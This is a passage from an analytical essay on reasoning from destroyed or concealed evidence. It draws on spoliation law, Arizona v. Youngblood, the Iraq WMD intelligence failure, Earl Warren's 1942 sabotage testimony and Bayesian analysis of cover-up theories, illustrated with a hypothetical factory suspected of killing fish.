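2. Did it lose the record by failing to take reasonable steps? A flood in a well-run computer room would not count.
3. Can other evidence restore or replace the record? If so, the judge should do nothing further.
4. Did the loss harm the other side? If so, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice".
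5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the record? Only then may the judge presume that it was unfavourable, tell jurors that they may or must do so, or decide the whole case against the party.

The committee wrote that even gross negligence "does not logically support that inference", because a record lost through carelessness could have favoured either side. If jurors presumed that a carelessly deleted page was unfavourable to the factory, the angling club could win because of a page that might well have cleared the factory.

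This reasoning is sound when everyone knows that the loss was careless. But often the court knows only that nobody has proved intent. Suppose the managers of another factory would delete the page 6% of the time under F and 3% of the time if the cause was natural (N), and a tenth of the pages they don't delete are lost through carelessness. The page is then missing 15.4% of the time under F and 12.7% under N. The ratio is 1.2, which raises the probability of F from 50% to 55%. The probability that someone deleted the missing page on purpose is only 32%, so a judge who requires intent to be more probable than not would refuse the adverse inference. An investigator doesn't have to meet that threshold and can use the ratio of 1.2.

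The committee allowed something similar. If the loss of a record has harmed the other side, a judge may let the parties present evidence about the loss and tell jurors to consider it with the other evidence, but may not invite them to infer that the record was unfavourable to the party that lost it.

Scheindlin and Orr think that requiring intent goes too far, because a careless loss can badly damage the other side's case. They would punish wrongdoing with financial penalties, which do not distort the evidence, and use the adverse-inference instruction mainly to restore the balance between the parties. Their argument for financial penalties is convincing, but restoring the balance is harder because the judge usually doesn't know which side the missing record would have helped.

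### Evidence the police let spoil

Criminal courts face the same problem, and the consequences of a mistake can be worse. In October 1983 a man abducted and sexually assaulted a ten-year-old boy in Pima County, Arizona. Police refrigerated the hospital swabs but not the boy's clothes, which carried stains from the attacker. The boy picked Larry Youngblood out of photographs. A police criminologist did not examine the clothes until January 1985 and could not determine a blood group from the stains.

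Experts for both sides told the jury what tests might have shown if the police had done them promptly or kept the clothes cold. The judge also gave an adverse inference instruction, telling jurors that if they found the state had lost evidence, they could "infer that the true fact is against the State's interest", but they still convicted Youngblood.

An Arizona appeals court overturned the conviction, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988). The majority held that losing potentially useful evidence violates a defendant's right to due process only if the police acted in bad faith. Chief Justice William Rehnquist argued that the police cannot keep everything that might conceivably matter, and that when they act in bad faith, their conduct indicates that the evidence could have helped the defendant.

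This was a reasonable account of what the loss proved. The police did not know what the stains would show. Justice John Paul Stevens added that they were still investigating the crime when they failed to refrigerate the clothes, so they had at least as much reason to preserve the evidence as any future defendant. They would presumably have been just as careless if Youngblood had been guilty, so the loss has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

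However, the stains could have been decisive. Justice Harry Blackmun pointed out in his dissent that they undoubtedly came from the attacker, that the local police laboratory could have tested them for blood type, and that the only evidence implicating Youngblood was the boy's testimony. He wanted courts to disregard the police's motives and ask whether the lost evidence could have cleared the defendant and whether anything comparable was available.

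Stevens agreed with the majority's result but thought its rule too broad. He argued that the jurors' refusal to draw the inference suggested that the lost evidence was "immaterial", because they must have found the rest of the case overwhelming. But according to the Innocence Project's *Larry Youngblood*, police tested the degraded evidence with newer DNA methods in 2000, and the results cleared Youngblood. In early 2001 the DNA profile matched another man, Walter Cruise, who was convicted of the crime in 2002.

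The jurors had been confident because they believed a mistaken identification, and their confidence was not evidence of what was in the stains that nobody had managed to test. The careless loss of evidence can be a good reason to keep a case open, even though it may be no reason to change the probability of a hypothesis.

### Inference or penalty

In *Missing Evidence*, the legal scholar Dale Nance (1991) distinguishes two inferences from suppression. The broad one is that the party knows it is in the wrong, and the narrow one is only that it thought a particular piece of evidence would damage its case. Nance considers the narrow inference much stronger, because people who are in the right may still fear losing. He cites an 1850 Massachusetts opinion in which the court observed that an innocent man under suspicion "may resort to deception". Even the narrow inference can fail if the evidence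 was embarrassing for some other reason, or if whoever threw it away never thought of it as evidence. The shredding in the river case probably means that the manager disliked what was on the page, but it is weaker evidence that the factory killed the fish.

Nance thinks a court should respond to the suppression of evidence whether the party responsible deserves to win or to lose, because the court cannot find out who deserves to win if the parties interfere with the evidence. If the responsible party deserves to lose, ruling against it is not enough, since it would probably have lost anyway.

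Suppose a factory has a 90% chance of losing a £1 million case over dead fish, so its expected loss is £900,000. Shredding its log would cut the chance to 40% if nobody noticed, but there is a 50% chance that the court would find out and decide the case against the factory. The expected loss after shredding is the average of £400,000 and £1 million, which is £700,000, so shredding saves the factory £200,000 on average. A separate fine of more than £400,000 for getting caught would outweigh that saving, and the court could impose it without deciding what killed the fish.

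Nance (2010), in *Adverse Inference About Adverse Inferences*, goes further and argues that courts should drastically limit juries' use of such inferences. He thinks they are ambiguous, can prejudice jurors, and involve the jury in policing how the parties handle evidence before trial, which is the judge's job. Judges have other tools for this, such as ordering payments or barring a party from contesting an issue. Barring the factory from contesting an issue changes the result of the case without requiring anyone to change their beliefs about the river.

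The law professor Chris Sanchirico also doubts the value of the instruction, but for a different reason. *Evidence Tampering* (Sanchirico, 2004) points out that a judge normally gives it only when there is some indication of what the missing evidence contained, and jurors can often hear that indication themselves. If the judge relies on a clerk's memory of a shredded page to justify an adverse inference, for example, jurors may count the same testimony twice. Sanchirico concludes that the instruction's effect, if it has one, "seems more punitive than accuracy-inducing".

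He is not sure that the instruction has much effect, because jurors may draw the inference without it. But in a 2003 federal ruling, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, the judge warned that an adverse inference instruction often ends the litigation. The instruction evidently did not sway the jurors in Youngblood's case. Its effect probably depends a good deal on its wording and on the strength of the other evidence.

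Sanchirico argues that trials should be judged not only by whether they discover the truth about the past, but also by how they influence behaviour before any dispute arises, such as how carefully a manufacturer designs its products. A manufacturer has less to gain from an unsafe design if it expects that hiding the evidence later will be costly. Most scholars of evidence assume that a trial exists to discover the truth, and they are dismayed that courts do so little about tampering.

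If courts aim to find the truth, they should detect tampering often and correct the verdicts it has distorted. If they aim to influence behaviour, they can rely more on heavy penalties for the few tamperers they catch, and correcting old verdicts matters less. Sanchirico thinks US law fits the second policy better. When he was writing, courts rarely punished tampering, but a federal sentence for obstruction or perjury was at least ten to sixteen months in prison, and the distorted verdict usually stood. This may be defensible for a legal system, but an origin investigation needs a correct answer, which a heavy fine for tampering does not provide.

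### What an investigator can borrow

A court has to decide for one side even when the evidence is evenly balanced, and in that case the party with the burden of proof loses. If an angling club sues a factory, the club has that burden, so the factory could win by destroying enough evidence. A presumption against the factory helps prevent this. An origin investigator does not need the presumption, because they can report that the cause is undetermined.

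A guilty factory may be content with that verdict, so there is still a case for punishing the shredding. But someone with the power to do so should punish it with a fine or the loss of a licence. If the investigator instead exaggerates the probability of F, other people will act on the wrong figure. If the fish actually died from a lack of oxygen, blaming the factory would leave that problem unsolved, and more fish could die the following summer.

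Some of the courts' practices are still useful to investigators. Under Rule 37(e), judges must first look for a replacement for a lost record before taking any other step. The committee also suggested that a judge might exclude evidence that the lost record could have contradicted. An investigator can still consider the manager's account of the week the fish died, but should give it less weight if the manager shredded the page that could have disproved it.

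The timing of the destruction matters too. Sanchirico observes that a manufacturer can seldom tell which of its records will be damaging in a future lawsuit, but that this becomes clearer as a trial approaches. A factory that discards old files every January probably isn't reacting to anything in them. If it shreds a single page the morning after the fish die, someone has probably read the page and seen why it might matter.

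The investigator should keep the misconduct separate from the cause of the deaths. She could state in her report that the manager deliberately shredded the page, and recommend a penalty. She could then add that the shredding makes F somewhat more probable, but that the cause is still undetermined.

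## Iraq's weapons: concealment by a state that had already disarmed

In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, largely because they believed that Saddam Hussein's government was hiding chemical and biological weapons and trying to build a nuclear one. The government had spent years hiding things from UN inspectors, but by then it was mostly hiding the history of weapons it no longer had. Investigators later searched the country and questioned its leaders, so Iraq is a rare case in which people inferred guilt from concealment and then found out whether they were right.

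### Weapons destroyed without records

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles under international supervision. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would check that it did so, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would deal with the nuclear programme. Iraq could not expect relief from economic sanctions until it complied.

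Iraqi scientists advised their government to admit everything at once, since inspectors could go anywhere and the programmes were too big to hide. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who oversaw the programmes, decided to admit only what he thought outsiders already knew. In *Cheaters Dilemma*, a lecture based on Iraqi and UN records, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2023) describes how quickly this failed. Inspectors soon photographed a convoy of trucks carrying off equipment usable only in a nuclear weapons programme. Iraq kept denying that it had one, but gave in within days.

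Iraq still had many weapons that it had not declared. In July 1991 Saddam ordered Kamel to destroy large numbers of them in secret, according to the 2004 final report of the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion. Iraqis blew up missiles and warheads, buried the remains in the desert and melted other items down.

Iraq admitted some of this in March 1992. According to an UNSCOM summary on the website of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), Iraq had declared 48 operational missiles and kept back 85. It had also declared 30 "special" warheads, meant for chemical or biological agents, and kept back 45. It had declared none of its biological weapons and did not admit making any until 1995.

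In a 1997 letter to the Security Council, Iraq said it had kept "no written and no visual records" because it had not expected to have to prove the destruction. That is believable, since the destruction was meant to hide that the weapons had ever existed. But unlike the factory manager, whose log was shredded, Iraq had never created the only records that could have cleared it.

### Balancing the books

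Inspectors tried to work out what was left by drawing up a material balance, much as an auditor would for a warehouse:

> unaccounted for = (imported + produced) − (used + lost in war + destroyed under supervision + shown to have been destroyed in secret)

UNSCOM could be sure only of what it had destroyed itself. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, UNSCOM could not verify how many chemical munitions Iraq had acquired and used before 1988, because neither Iraq nor its former suppliers had provided enough evidence. It also could not account for some 16,000 empty munitions and 550 filled with mustard agent that existed in 1991, mainly because of the secret destruction. About 4,000 tons of the chemicals needed to make such agents were also unaccounted for.

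These totals are less alarming than they sound, because each is a small difference between large, uncertain numbers. Suppose a country made 100,000 shells, fired 80,000 in a war, lost 12,000 to bombing and handed over 7,000. That leaves a balance of 1,000. If nobody counted carefully during the war, the figure for shells fired could easily be wrong by 2%, or 1,600 shells, which is more than the balance. The balance therefore mainly reflects how inaccurate the records are. With errors of that typical size (a standard deviation of 1,600), a balance of 1,000 is only about 1.2 times as probable if the country is hiding 1,000 shells as if it is hiding none.

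Iraq made matters worse by lying about the destruction. Its officials said that 15 special warheads had reached a site called Nibai on 8 July 1991 and been destroyed there the next day, and they produced a document to support this. Aerial photographs from 9 July showed no warheads and no sign of destruction. Officials also took inspectors to Bismayah, where they said they had destroyed missile launchers that July. UNSCOM marked the spots with crosses, compared them with photographs from the time, and again saw no activity. Iraq changed the date to October 1991 only after this. It had coached witnesses to support the false story until August 1997.

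The photographs showed that Iraq's account of when and where it had destroyed the weapons was false, but they did not show that the weapons still existed. According to the corrected account, the launchers were gone by the end of 1991. UNSCOM found that some Iraqi accounts were true. By then, though, inspectors had little reason to trust any of Iraq's accounts, or even the wreckage, because Iraqis had moved and planted pieces of destroyed weapons at some of the sites.

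### From "unaccounted for" to "still hidden"

UN weapons inspections in Iraq stopped when UNSCOM's inspectors left in December 1998 and resumed in November 2002 under a successor body, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), dated two weeks before the invasion, groups about 100 open questions into 29 clusters. Inspectors left a question open when they lacked convincing evidence or, in a few cases, when the evidence contradicted Iraq's account. Iraq might therefore still have been storing the anthrax listed as unresolved, or might have poured it into the ground in 1991.

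US intelligence agencies drew a much firmer conclusion in the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, their joint assessment for policymakers. They judged that Iraq had biological weapons, had resumed making chemical ones and probably had a stockpile of up to 500 tons. An analyst who infers a usable stockpile from a gap in the accounts has to assume that the missing items existed, that Iraq kept them and that they still worked. The last assumption was weak even if the others were right. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) suggested that analysts had failed to track how far the weapons and agents known from 1991 had degraded, and may have wrongly assumed that production would keep growing regardless of inspections.

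The analysis also relied heavily on information from before late 1998 and on untested assumptions, according to a review group reporting to the CIA. Some of the newer information was false. Nearly everything the agencies believed about mobile biological weapons factories came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission, chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, to find out what had gone wrong. The *Case Study* of Iraq in its 2005 report accepts that it was reasonable for analysts to suspect that Saddam still had weapons, but faults them for coming to treat that hypothesis as a presumption. They came to require evidence that Iraq did not have weapons, and some took contradictory information as a sign that Iraq was still hiding things.

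The commission's clearest example is the aluminium tubes that Iraq tried to buy. Most agencies thought they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium for bombs. Iraq said they were for rockets, and analysts called this a "cover story". The analysts were right to give Iraq's word little weight, because a guilty government would have said the same. But the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. That match did not depend on Iraq's honesty, and it should have counted heavily against the centrifuge theory.

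According to Braut-Hegghammer, the political scientist Robert Jervis found analysts surprisingly incurious about Iraq's behavior. When they saw Iraq hiding something, they concluded at once that it was protecting weapons, and discounted the possibility that it was hiding embarrassing or criminal facts about its past. James Wirtz, who studies intelligence failures, told Defense Media Network that the analysts thought no rational leader would accept such consequences if he had nothing to hide. Saddam did have something to hide, but it wasn't a stockpile, so Nance's narrow inference, that people who suppress evidence fear what it shows, was correct for Iraq, while the broad inference to guilt was wrong.

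### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The Iraq Survey Group had some 1,750 staff and had visited 1,200 suspect sites by October 2004, when its head, Charles Duelfer, testified to the Senate. The record of that hearing, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Report of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2005), confirms that the group had found no stockpiles, no mobile biological factories, no sign that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear weapons programme after 1991 and no credible indication that it had made chemical weapons since then. The group concluded that the aluminium tubes were for rockets. The intelligence agencies had been right about one main point, that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the UN allowed.

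This negative result was far stronger than any before the war. The searchers no longer needed a hostile government's permission to enter a building, and they could question captured officials, who had less reason to protect a regime that had fallen. They also learned about the 1991 order to destroy the weapons, which was better evidence of disarmament than an empty bunker. A hidden stockpile could not be ruled out in a country of that size, but anyone who still believed in one now had to explain why nobody had used it, sold it or offered it to the Americans in return for favourable treatment.

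The group found evidence that Saddam was still interested in such weapons. Many officials close to him had heard him say, or had inferred, that he meant to resume the programmes once sanctions ended. He wanted Iraq's weapons scientists to stay in the country and keep their knowledge in their heads. Outsiders therefore had good reason to suspect that he intended to rebuild, but the agencies had reported in 2002 that Iraq already had a stockpile.

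### Why a disarmed state looked guilty

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes the choice the Iraqi leadership faced. Whenever it admitted something new, it proved that its earlier declarations had been false and made an end to sanctions less likely, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place.

In 1995, after UNSCOM had gathered strong evidence of a biological weapons programme, Iraq's leaders argued about whether to admit it. The deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, wanted to admit the programme and end the matter. Kamel objected that Iraq had hidden its biological weapons inside its false declarations about chemical ones, so an admission would reopen every file. As a compromise, Iraq admitted on 1 July that it had produced biological agents on a large scale but denied putting them into weapons, a denial hardly anyone could believe.

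In August Kamel fled to Jordan. The government did not know what he would reveal, so it left boxes of documents on a chicken farm he owned and steered inspectors towards them. Reid Pauly's *Sanctions with Inspectors* (2025) recounts that the CIA later judged this a genuine, if face-saving, attempt to come clean, and decided that major concealment ended that year. At the time, though, the boxes showed how much Iraq had been hiding, so sceptics concluded that there must be more. Time quotes the agency's admission that "clumsy but genuine Iraqi moves toward transparency" seemed to confirm that Iraq was concealing weapons. By the risk principle, handing over the documents should have counted in Iraq's favour, but it did not.

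Iraq also had little prospect of a reward for full disclosure. In March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said her government did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Some of the secrets were also dangerous to reveal. Iraq had tested biological weapons on political prisoners, and its officials talked among themselves about the Nuremberg trials. Iraq's security services had carried out much of the secret destruction of weapons, and the leadership refused to expose them, so Iraq could not give a full account even of its own disarmament.

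Saddam also had trouble getting his subordinates to cooperate. Some senior officials did not believe him when he told them that Iraq had no weapons. Before the war, ministers spent hours pleading with their staff to believe that the order to help inspectors was genuine. Some people still hid valuable papers, including centrifuge designs, and a few hid them in their own gardens. Some hoped to profit from the papers, and others were waiting for the regime to fall. Anyone who caught a scientist burying a centrifuge drawing would naturally have assumed that he was acting for the state.

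Iraq's efforts to avoid suspicion also backfired. In late 2002, Iraqi officials told their staff never to mention nerve gas in any communication. Iraq had none, and the officials were afraid that a stray remark would sound like a violation, but outsiders took such precautions as attempts to remove evidence.

Pauly thinks this account blames Iraqi mismanagement too much. In his view, the larger problem was that the United States could not convincingly promise to stop punishing Iraq if it confessed. Iraq therefore tended to admit only what its opponents could already prove, and it confessed freely in 1995 because Kamel had probably told them everything anyway. The two accounts are complementary, since Pauly's explains why the leadership held back before 1995 and Braut-Hegghammer's helps explain why Iraq kept looking guilty after its leaders had ordered people to cooperate.

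A more familiar explanation is that Saddam was bluffing. In June 2004 he told an FBI agent that fear of Iran was a main reason he had misled the world about his weapons, according to a record published by the National Security Archive (2013). The political scientist David Lake writes on Duck of Minerva that Saddam may also have wanted to frighten Iraq's own Shia majority. UN inspectors had suggested something like this to Washington and London in 1992, so the idea was not invented after the 2003 war to explain the missing weapons.

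Pauly found no new support for the theory that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran in the captured records, which include recordings of his private meetings. The records show that Iraqi leaders feared punishment for what they admitted. The recordings deserve more weight than what Saddam told his interrogator after his capture, because he may well have preferred to be remembered as a clever strategist. A government trying to bluff also would not have submitted thousands of pages denying that it had the weapons, as Iraq did in December 2002. Fear of Iran may have played some part, especially in the early years, but Iraq's behaviour makes sense without it.

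### Proving a negative

After Kamel's defection, inspectors increasingly expected Iraq to prove that it had nothing left, but showing them an empty warehouse could not rule out weapons hidden elsewhere. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* calls such proof a "mission impossible" in many cases and warns that "proving the negative is a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections".

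UNMOVIC contrasts Iraq with South Africa and Libya, which admitted their past programmes and invited inspectors to verify what they said. Those inspections went smoothly, and the inspectors accepted both countries' declarations. South Africa had also dismantled its nuclear bombs before publicly admitting it had built them, so secret destruction cannot fully explain the difference. But South Africa then volunteered an account of what it had done. Inspectors can test such an account because it implies that certain records, materials and witnesses should exist and agree with one another, and each successful check makes the rest of the account more believable. Iraq began with a false account and replaced it piece by piece as inspectors disproved it, so even the true parts were hard to believe.

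Iraq still had some options in 2003. For each cluster of open questions, UNMOVIC listed steps that Iraq could take, partly to protect it from changing demands. Iraqi officials also proposed ways of resolving the remaining doubts about 1991, and Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, thought these could have worked within months. The proposals could not have accounted for every shell, but UNMOVIC was prepared to make up for some of the gaps with continued monitoring. Monitoring provides more useful information than the material balance, because inspectors who watch a country's factories can tell whether it is making weapons now, even if nobody ever learns what happened to 550 mustard shells in 1991.

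### Which step failed

The suspicion that Iraq was hiding weapons was reasonable. In November 1990 US analysts judged that Iraq probably would not have a bomb until the late 1990s, because they had detected no coordinated nuclear weapons programme. After the Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had been much closer than almost anyone expected. Iraq then lied about nearly every weapons programme it had. Few Iraqis knew about some of Saddam's decisions to disarm, and the WMD Commission thought that doubts would have remained even if a spy had reached one of those Iraqis.

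Analysts made two later errors that are harder to defend. They badly underestimated how likely Iraq was to conceal things even if it had disarmed, and they gave too little weight to what inspectors did and did not find in 2002 and 2003. Invented figures can illustrate how much each error matters. Suppose an analyst starts from even odds that Iraq is armed, and that an armed Iraq had a 95% chance of behaving suspiciously. Suppose also that inspectors had a 60% chance of finding a stockpile if one existed, and would never have reported one that didn't.

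| Chance that a disarmed Iraq would behave suspiciously | Probability of a stockpile, given the suspicious behaviour | The same after inspectors find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 79% |
| 80% | 54% | 32% |

An analyst who thinks that a disarmed state would seldom behave suspiciously is still 79% confident after the inspections that Iraq has weapons. The inspections lower the analyst's confidence by 11 points, while correcting the belief about disarmed states lowers it by 36. Without that correction, the inspectors would have needed a detection probability of nearly 90% to bring the analyst down to even odds.

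The agencies completed their estimate in October 2002, before inspectors returned, so they cannot have reached it by ignoring what the inspectors found. The original error was to treat concealment as strong evidence of weapons, when Iraq's case met none of the three conditions for inferring guilt from suppression. Analysts could have known much of this at the time. Iraqi secrecy was plainly routine, Albright had said publicly that compliance on weapons would not be enough to end sanctions, and the inspectors' theory about Iran offered at least one innocent motive for the concealment.

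Neglecting the inspections was a smaller error in the calculation but a less excusable one. By March 2003 the IAEA had told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. UNMOVIC had found no stockpiles either, although its inspectors had been back for less than four months and still had many questions. An analyst who believed that Iraq was very good at hiding things could reasonably have treated these results as weak evidence, because skilled deception lowers the chance of detection. Even then, an empty site should have either lowered the odds that Iraq had weapons or left them unchanged. Some analysts instead took evidence against their theory as a sign of successful deception, so no inspection could have corrected their original mistake.

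## Explaining missing evidence by a cover-up

Six decades before the invasion of Iraq, Earl Warren, then attorney general of California and later chief justice of the United States, drew a similar conclusion from a lack of evidence. On 21 February 1942, eleven weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, he told a congressional committee in San Francisco that Japanese Americans might sabotage the state's factories and bases. According to the Los Angeles Times (2021), neither the FBI nor the military had found any evidence of sabotage.

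In *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren, Attorney General of the State of California*, Warren called the absence of sabotage "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He believed that the saboteurs had set a later date and were lulling everyone into a false sense of security. The committee's chairman suggested that they would be fools to "tip their hands now", and Warren agreed.

Warren made a cover-up assumption, which is an assumption added to a hypothesis that the expected evidence is missing because someone hid it. He assumed that the saboteurs were hiding themselves by doing nothing. Such assumptions can be true, as the KGB's seizure of the medical records at Sverdlovsk shows, so an investigator can't reject them all.

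Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, objects that sabotage and the absence of sabotage cannot both support the same hypothesis. If sabotage would have made a secret network of saboteurs more probable, then by the risk principle eleven weeks without sabotage must have made such a network less probable.

### What a theory of delayed sabotage predicts

Warren's defenders can reply that his hypothesis was more specific. A disciplined network planning one large strike would avoid small attacks beforehand, so the hypothesis does predict no early sabotage. Warren himself said that sporadic sabotage would have alerted the authorities and ruined any larger plan.

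The reply is partly right. To test it, we need three hypotheses instead of two, and some invented figures:

| Hypothesis | Probability beforehand | Chance of eleven quiet weeks | Probability after the quiet | Probability if there had been small attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A network is waiting to strike | 20% | 90% | 22% | 11% |
| Saboteurs are acting separately | 20% | 20% | 5% | 89% |
| There are no saboteurs | 60% | 100% | 73% | 0% |

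The absence of sabotage makes a waiting network slightly more probable, because it nearly rules out saboteurs who would have acted separately. But it favours innocence more, and the chance that there are any saboteurs falls from 40% to 27%.

Warren seems to have taken the saboteurs' existence for granted. He told the committee that anyone who assumed the enemy had planned no sabotage was living in "a fool's paradise". If the saboteurs' existence were certain, the absence of sabotage would raise the chance that they were organised from 50% to 82%, and his conclusion about their timing would be reasonable. But he overlooked that the absence of sabotage also made it less likely that saboteurs existed.

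Defenders of the reply must also accept that, if quiet supports a waiting network, a few small fires in January would have counted against one, as the last column shows. Warren probably would not have told the committee that recent arson had eased his fears of a coordinated attack. He also treated Japanese residents' silence as suspicious. He had asked roughly 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever given them information about subversive activity. They all said no, which Warren found "almost unbelievable", but residents who knew of no plot would have had nothing to report.

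A theory of delayed sabotage must also lose support if the expected moment passes without sabotage. Warren said that nobody knew the date, but he agreed with the chairman that the sabotage would coincide with an attack. The attack on Pearl Harbor had already tested this. Hawaii had a larger population of Japanese descent than California, and investigators found no sabotage there during the raid. Few people on the mainland knew this, partly because the navy secretary had publicly blamed a fifth column, meaning secret supporters of the enemy. According to a federal commission's report, available online from the National Park Service, people defending Japanese Americans did not know it either, and they often had to argue that the mainland population was different from Hawaii's.

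The army then removed Japanese Americans from the West Coast, so continued quiet there was no longer much evidence of what they would have done if they had stayed. Warren later regretted his testimony. The Virginia Quarterly Review quotes his admission that it had been wrong to act "without positive evidence of disloyalty".

### Swapped samples

In the river case, a negative result from the independent laboratory's test (80% detection, 5% false positives) lowers the probability that the factory is to blame (F) from 50% to 17%. An angler who still blames the factory says the manager must have swapped the samples for clean fish on the way to the laboratory.

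How much this helps depends on how often a guilty factory would swap samples. Assume for simplicity that swapped samples always test negative and that an innocent factory never swaps them. If guilty factories swap samples 10% of the time, the probability of a negative test under F is 10% + (90% × 20%) = 28%. The likelihood ratio is then 0.28/0.95 = 0.29, compared with 0.21 if they never swap samples.

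| How often a guilty factory would swap the samples | Likelihood ratio of a negative | Probability of F afterwards | Probability that the factory is guilty and swapped them, before and after the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.21 | 17% | 0%, 0% |
| 10% | 0.29 | 23% | 5%, 8% |
| 50% | 0.63 | 39% | 25%, 32% |
| 90% | 0.97 | 49% | 45%, 48% |

Assuming a cover-up protects F only as far as a cover-up was already probable. If that probability was 10%, the assumption protects F very little, and if it was 90%, the test no longer matters much.

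The right-hand column helps explain why cover-up stories are persuasive. With a 10% chance of swapping, the negative result raises the probability of the angler's full story from 5% to 8%, even though it cuts the probability that the factory is guilty by more than half. He may notice that the result fits his story and feel encouraged, when it should have made him less confident that the factory is guilty.

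Before the result arrives, the investigator should therefore estimate how likely a guilty factory is to swap the samples. If the factory is guilty, a negative result raises the chance of a swap from 10% to 36%, so an investigator who thought a swap unlikely and is now certain of it has overreacted.

An angler who claims from the start that swapping is 90% likely must also accept that a positive result would be only weak evidence of guilt. On his figures, the test would be positive in 8% of guilty cases and 5% of innocent ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.6 instead of 16.

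### Which assumption takes the blame

Philosophers of science have long studied a general form of this problem. A hypothesis seldom predicts anything without background assumptions, such as that the instruments work and that nobody has tampered with the samples. When the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but logic alone doesn't determine which.

Strevens proposed a Bayesian way of dividing the blame in 2001, and Poth and Dolega, in *Believing Conspiracy Theories*, apply it to conspiracy beliefs. Let *h* be the main hypothesis and *a* the background assumption. If a finding refutes the two together, and affects *h* in no other way, then

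> P(*h* after the finding) = P(*h*) × (1 − P(*a* if *h*)) ÷ (1 − P(*a* if *h*) × P(*h*))

For the river, *h* is F and *a* is the assumption that nobody swapped the samples. Suppose the test is always accurate and a guilty factory would swap the samples 10% of the time, so P(*a* if *h*) is 90%. After a negative result, an investigator who initially gave F a probability of 50% should lower it to 9%. One who started at 90% should lower it only to 47%, because someone more confident that the factory is guilty has more reason to suspect that the samples were swapped.

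Poth and Dolega conclude that people can keep believing a conspiracy theory despite contrary evidence without breaking any rule of probability. They think the irrationality lies in a set of beliefs that never settles on well-confirmed ones in the long run. This seems right, but it means that someone who assumes a cover-up must justify their starting probabilities as well as update them correctly.

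### Rescuing a theory after the fact

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it. He recognised that people can always save a theory by adding an assumption after evidence contradicts it, which is called an ad hoc rescue. He objected to assumptions that only protect the theory but accepted those that make it easier to test.

Astronomy provides an example of each outcome. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Some astronomers assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to the predicted position. When Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. Both assumptions were reasonable because astronomers could use them to work out where to look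 for the missing planet.

Assuming a cover-up often makes a theory harder to test. Cardiff University's *The epistemic predicament of the conspiracy theorist* explains that a believer can claim the conspirators faked any contrary evidence, and may even count the fake as further evidence of the conspiracy. Critics say this makes the theory unfalsifiable.

Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, thinks that criticizing cover-up explanations as unfalsifiable overlooks that people, unlike nature, can deliberately obstruct an investigation. Richard Nixon tried to divert the Watergate investigation, while neutrinos are merely hard to detect. Investigators who had strictly demanded falsifiability would have given up on Watergate too early. It isn't ad hoc to expect misleading evidence from someone with the motive and the means to produce it.

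Keeley also warns against making too much of facts that the official account leaves unexplained. Some of the available data will always be wrong, so even the best theory should not fit all of it. A theory that adds conspirators to explain every stray report may be explaining reports that are mistaken.

### How many people would have to lie

Keeley's own objection is that the longer a plot goes uncovered, the more people a conspiracy theory has to include in it. His example is the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. According to one theory, a federal law enforcement agency had been watching the bombers, failed to stop them and covered up its failure. At first the theory implicated only some of the agency's staff and their superiors. But the FBI investigated and reported no such thing, so believers had to add the FBI to the plot, and then journalists who should have found the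 story.

Each person or institution added to the supposed cover-up makes the theory less believable. It also gives the believer less reason to trust their other beliefs, since most of what anyone knows comes from institutions and other people. Keeley's extreme example is Holocaust denial. A conspiracy able to fake that much evidence could fake almost anything, so a consistent denier would have little reason to believe any other history.

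A cover-up is easier to believe when one person could have carried it out. The number of people involved matters less than how independently they act. Suppose three laboratories test fish from the river, their errors are independent, and all report negatives. If each laboratory's samples would have to be swapped separately, and each swap has a 10% chance of happening in guilty cases, the three negatives lower F from 50% to 2.5%. If one manager supplied all the samples, and a guilty manager would swap the whole batch 10% of the time, F falls only to 11%.

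It is also easy to exaggerate how many people a cover-up needs. An employee who delivers a sealed box does not have to know that somebody switched its contents. The philosopher Lee Basham adds that an institution can keep a matter hidden by neglecting to investigate it, without orders from above. An investigator should count only the people who would have had to know the truth and keep quiet. By that standard, Warren's theory required a lot, because every member of a large network had to avoid striking early or talking to the police.

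1000-Word Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* (2020) points out that only theories about plots with pervasive influence over public institutions require such widespread distrust. Keeley's objection is therefore strong against the claim that the Holocaust was faked, but weak against the claim that a factory manager swapped a box of fish.

### Open societies and secrets nobody has exposed

In *Conspiracy Theories*, the legal scholars Sunstein and Vermeule (2009) build on Keeley's argument and describe conspiracy theories as self-sealing, because anyone who offers contrary evidence can be dismissed as an agent or dupe of the conspirators. They accept that some conspiracy theories are true, but argue that theories about dark secrets are usually unjustified in an open society, where a free press and competing institutions make such secrets hard to keep. Distrust of official accounts makes much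 more sense in a closed society, where the government controls the news.

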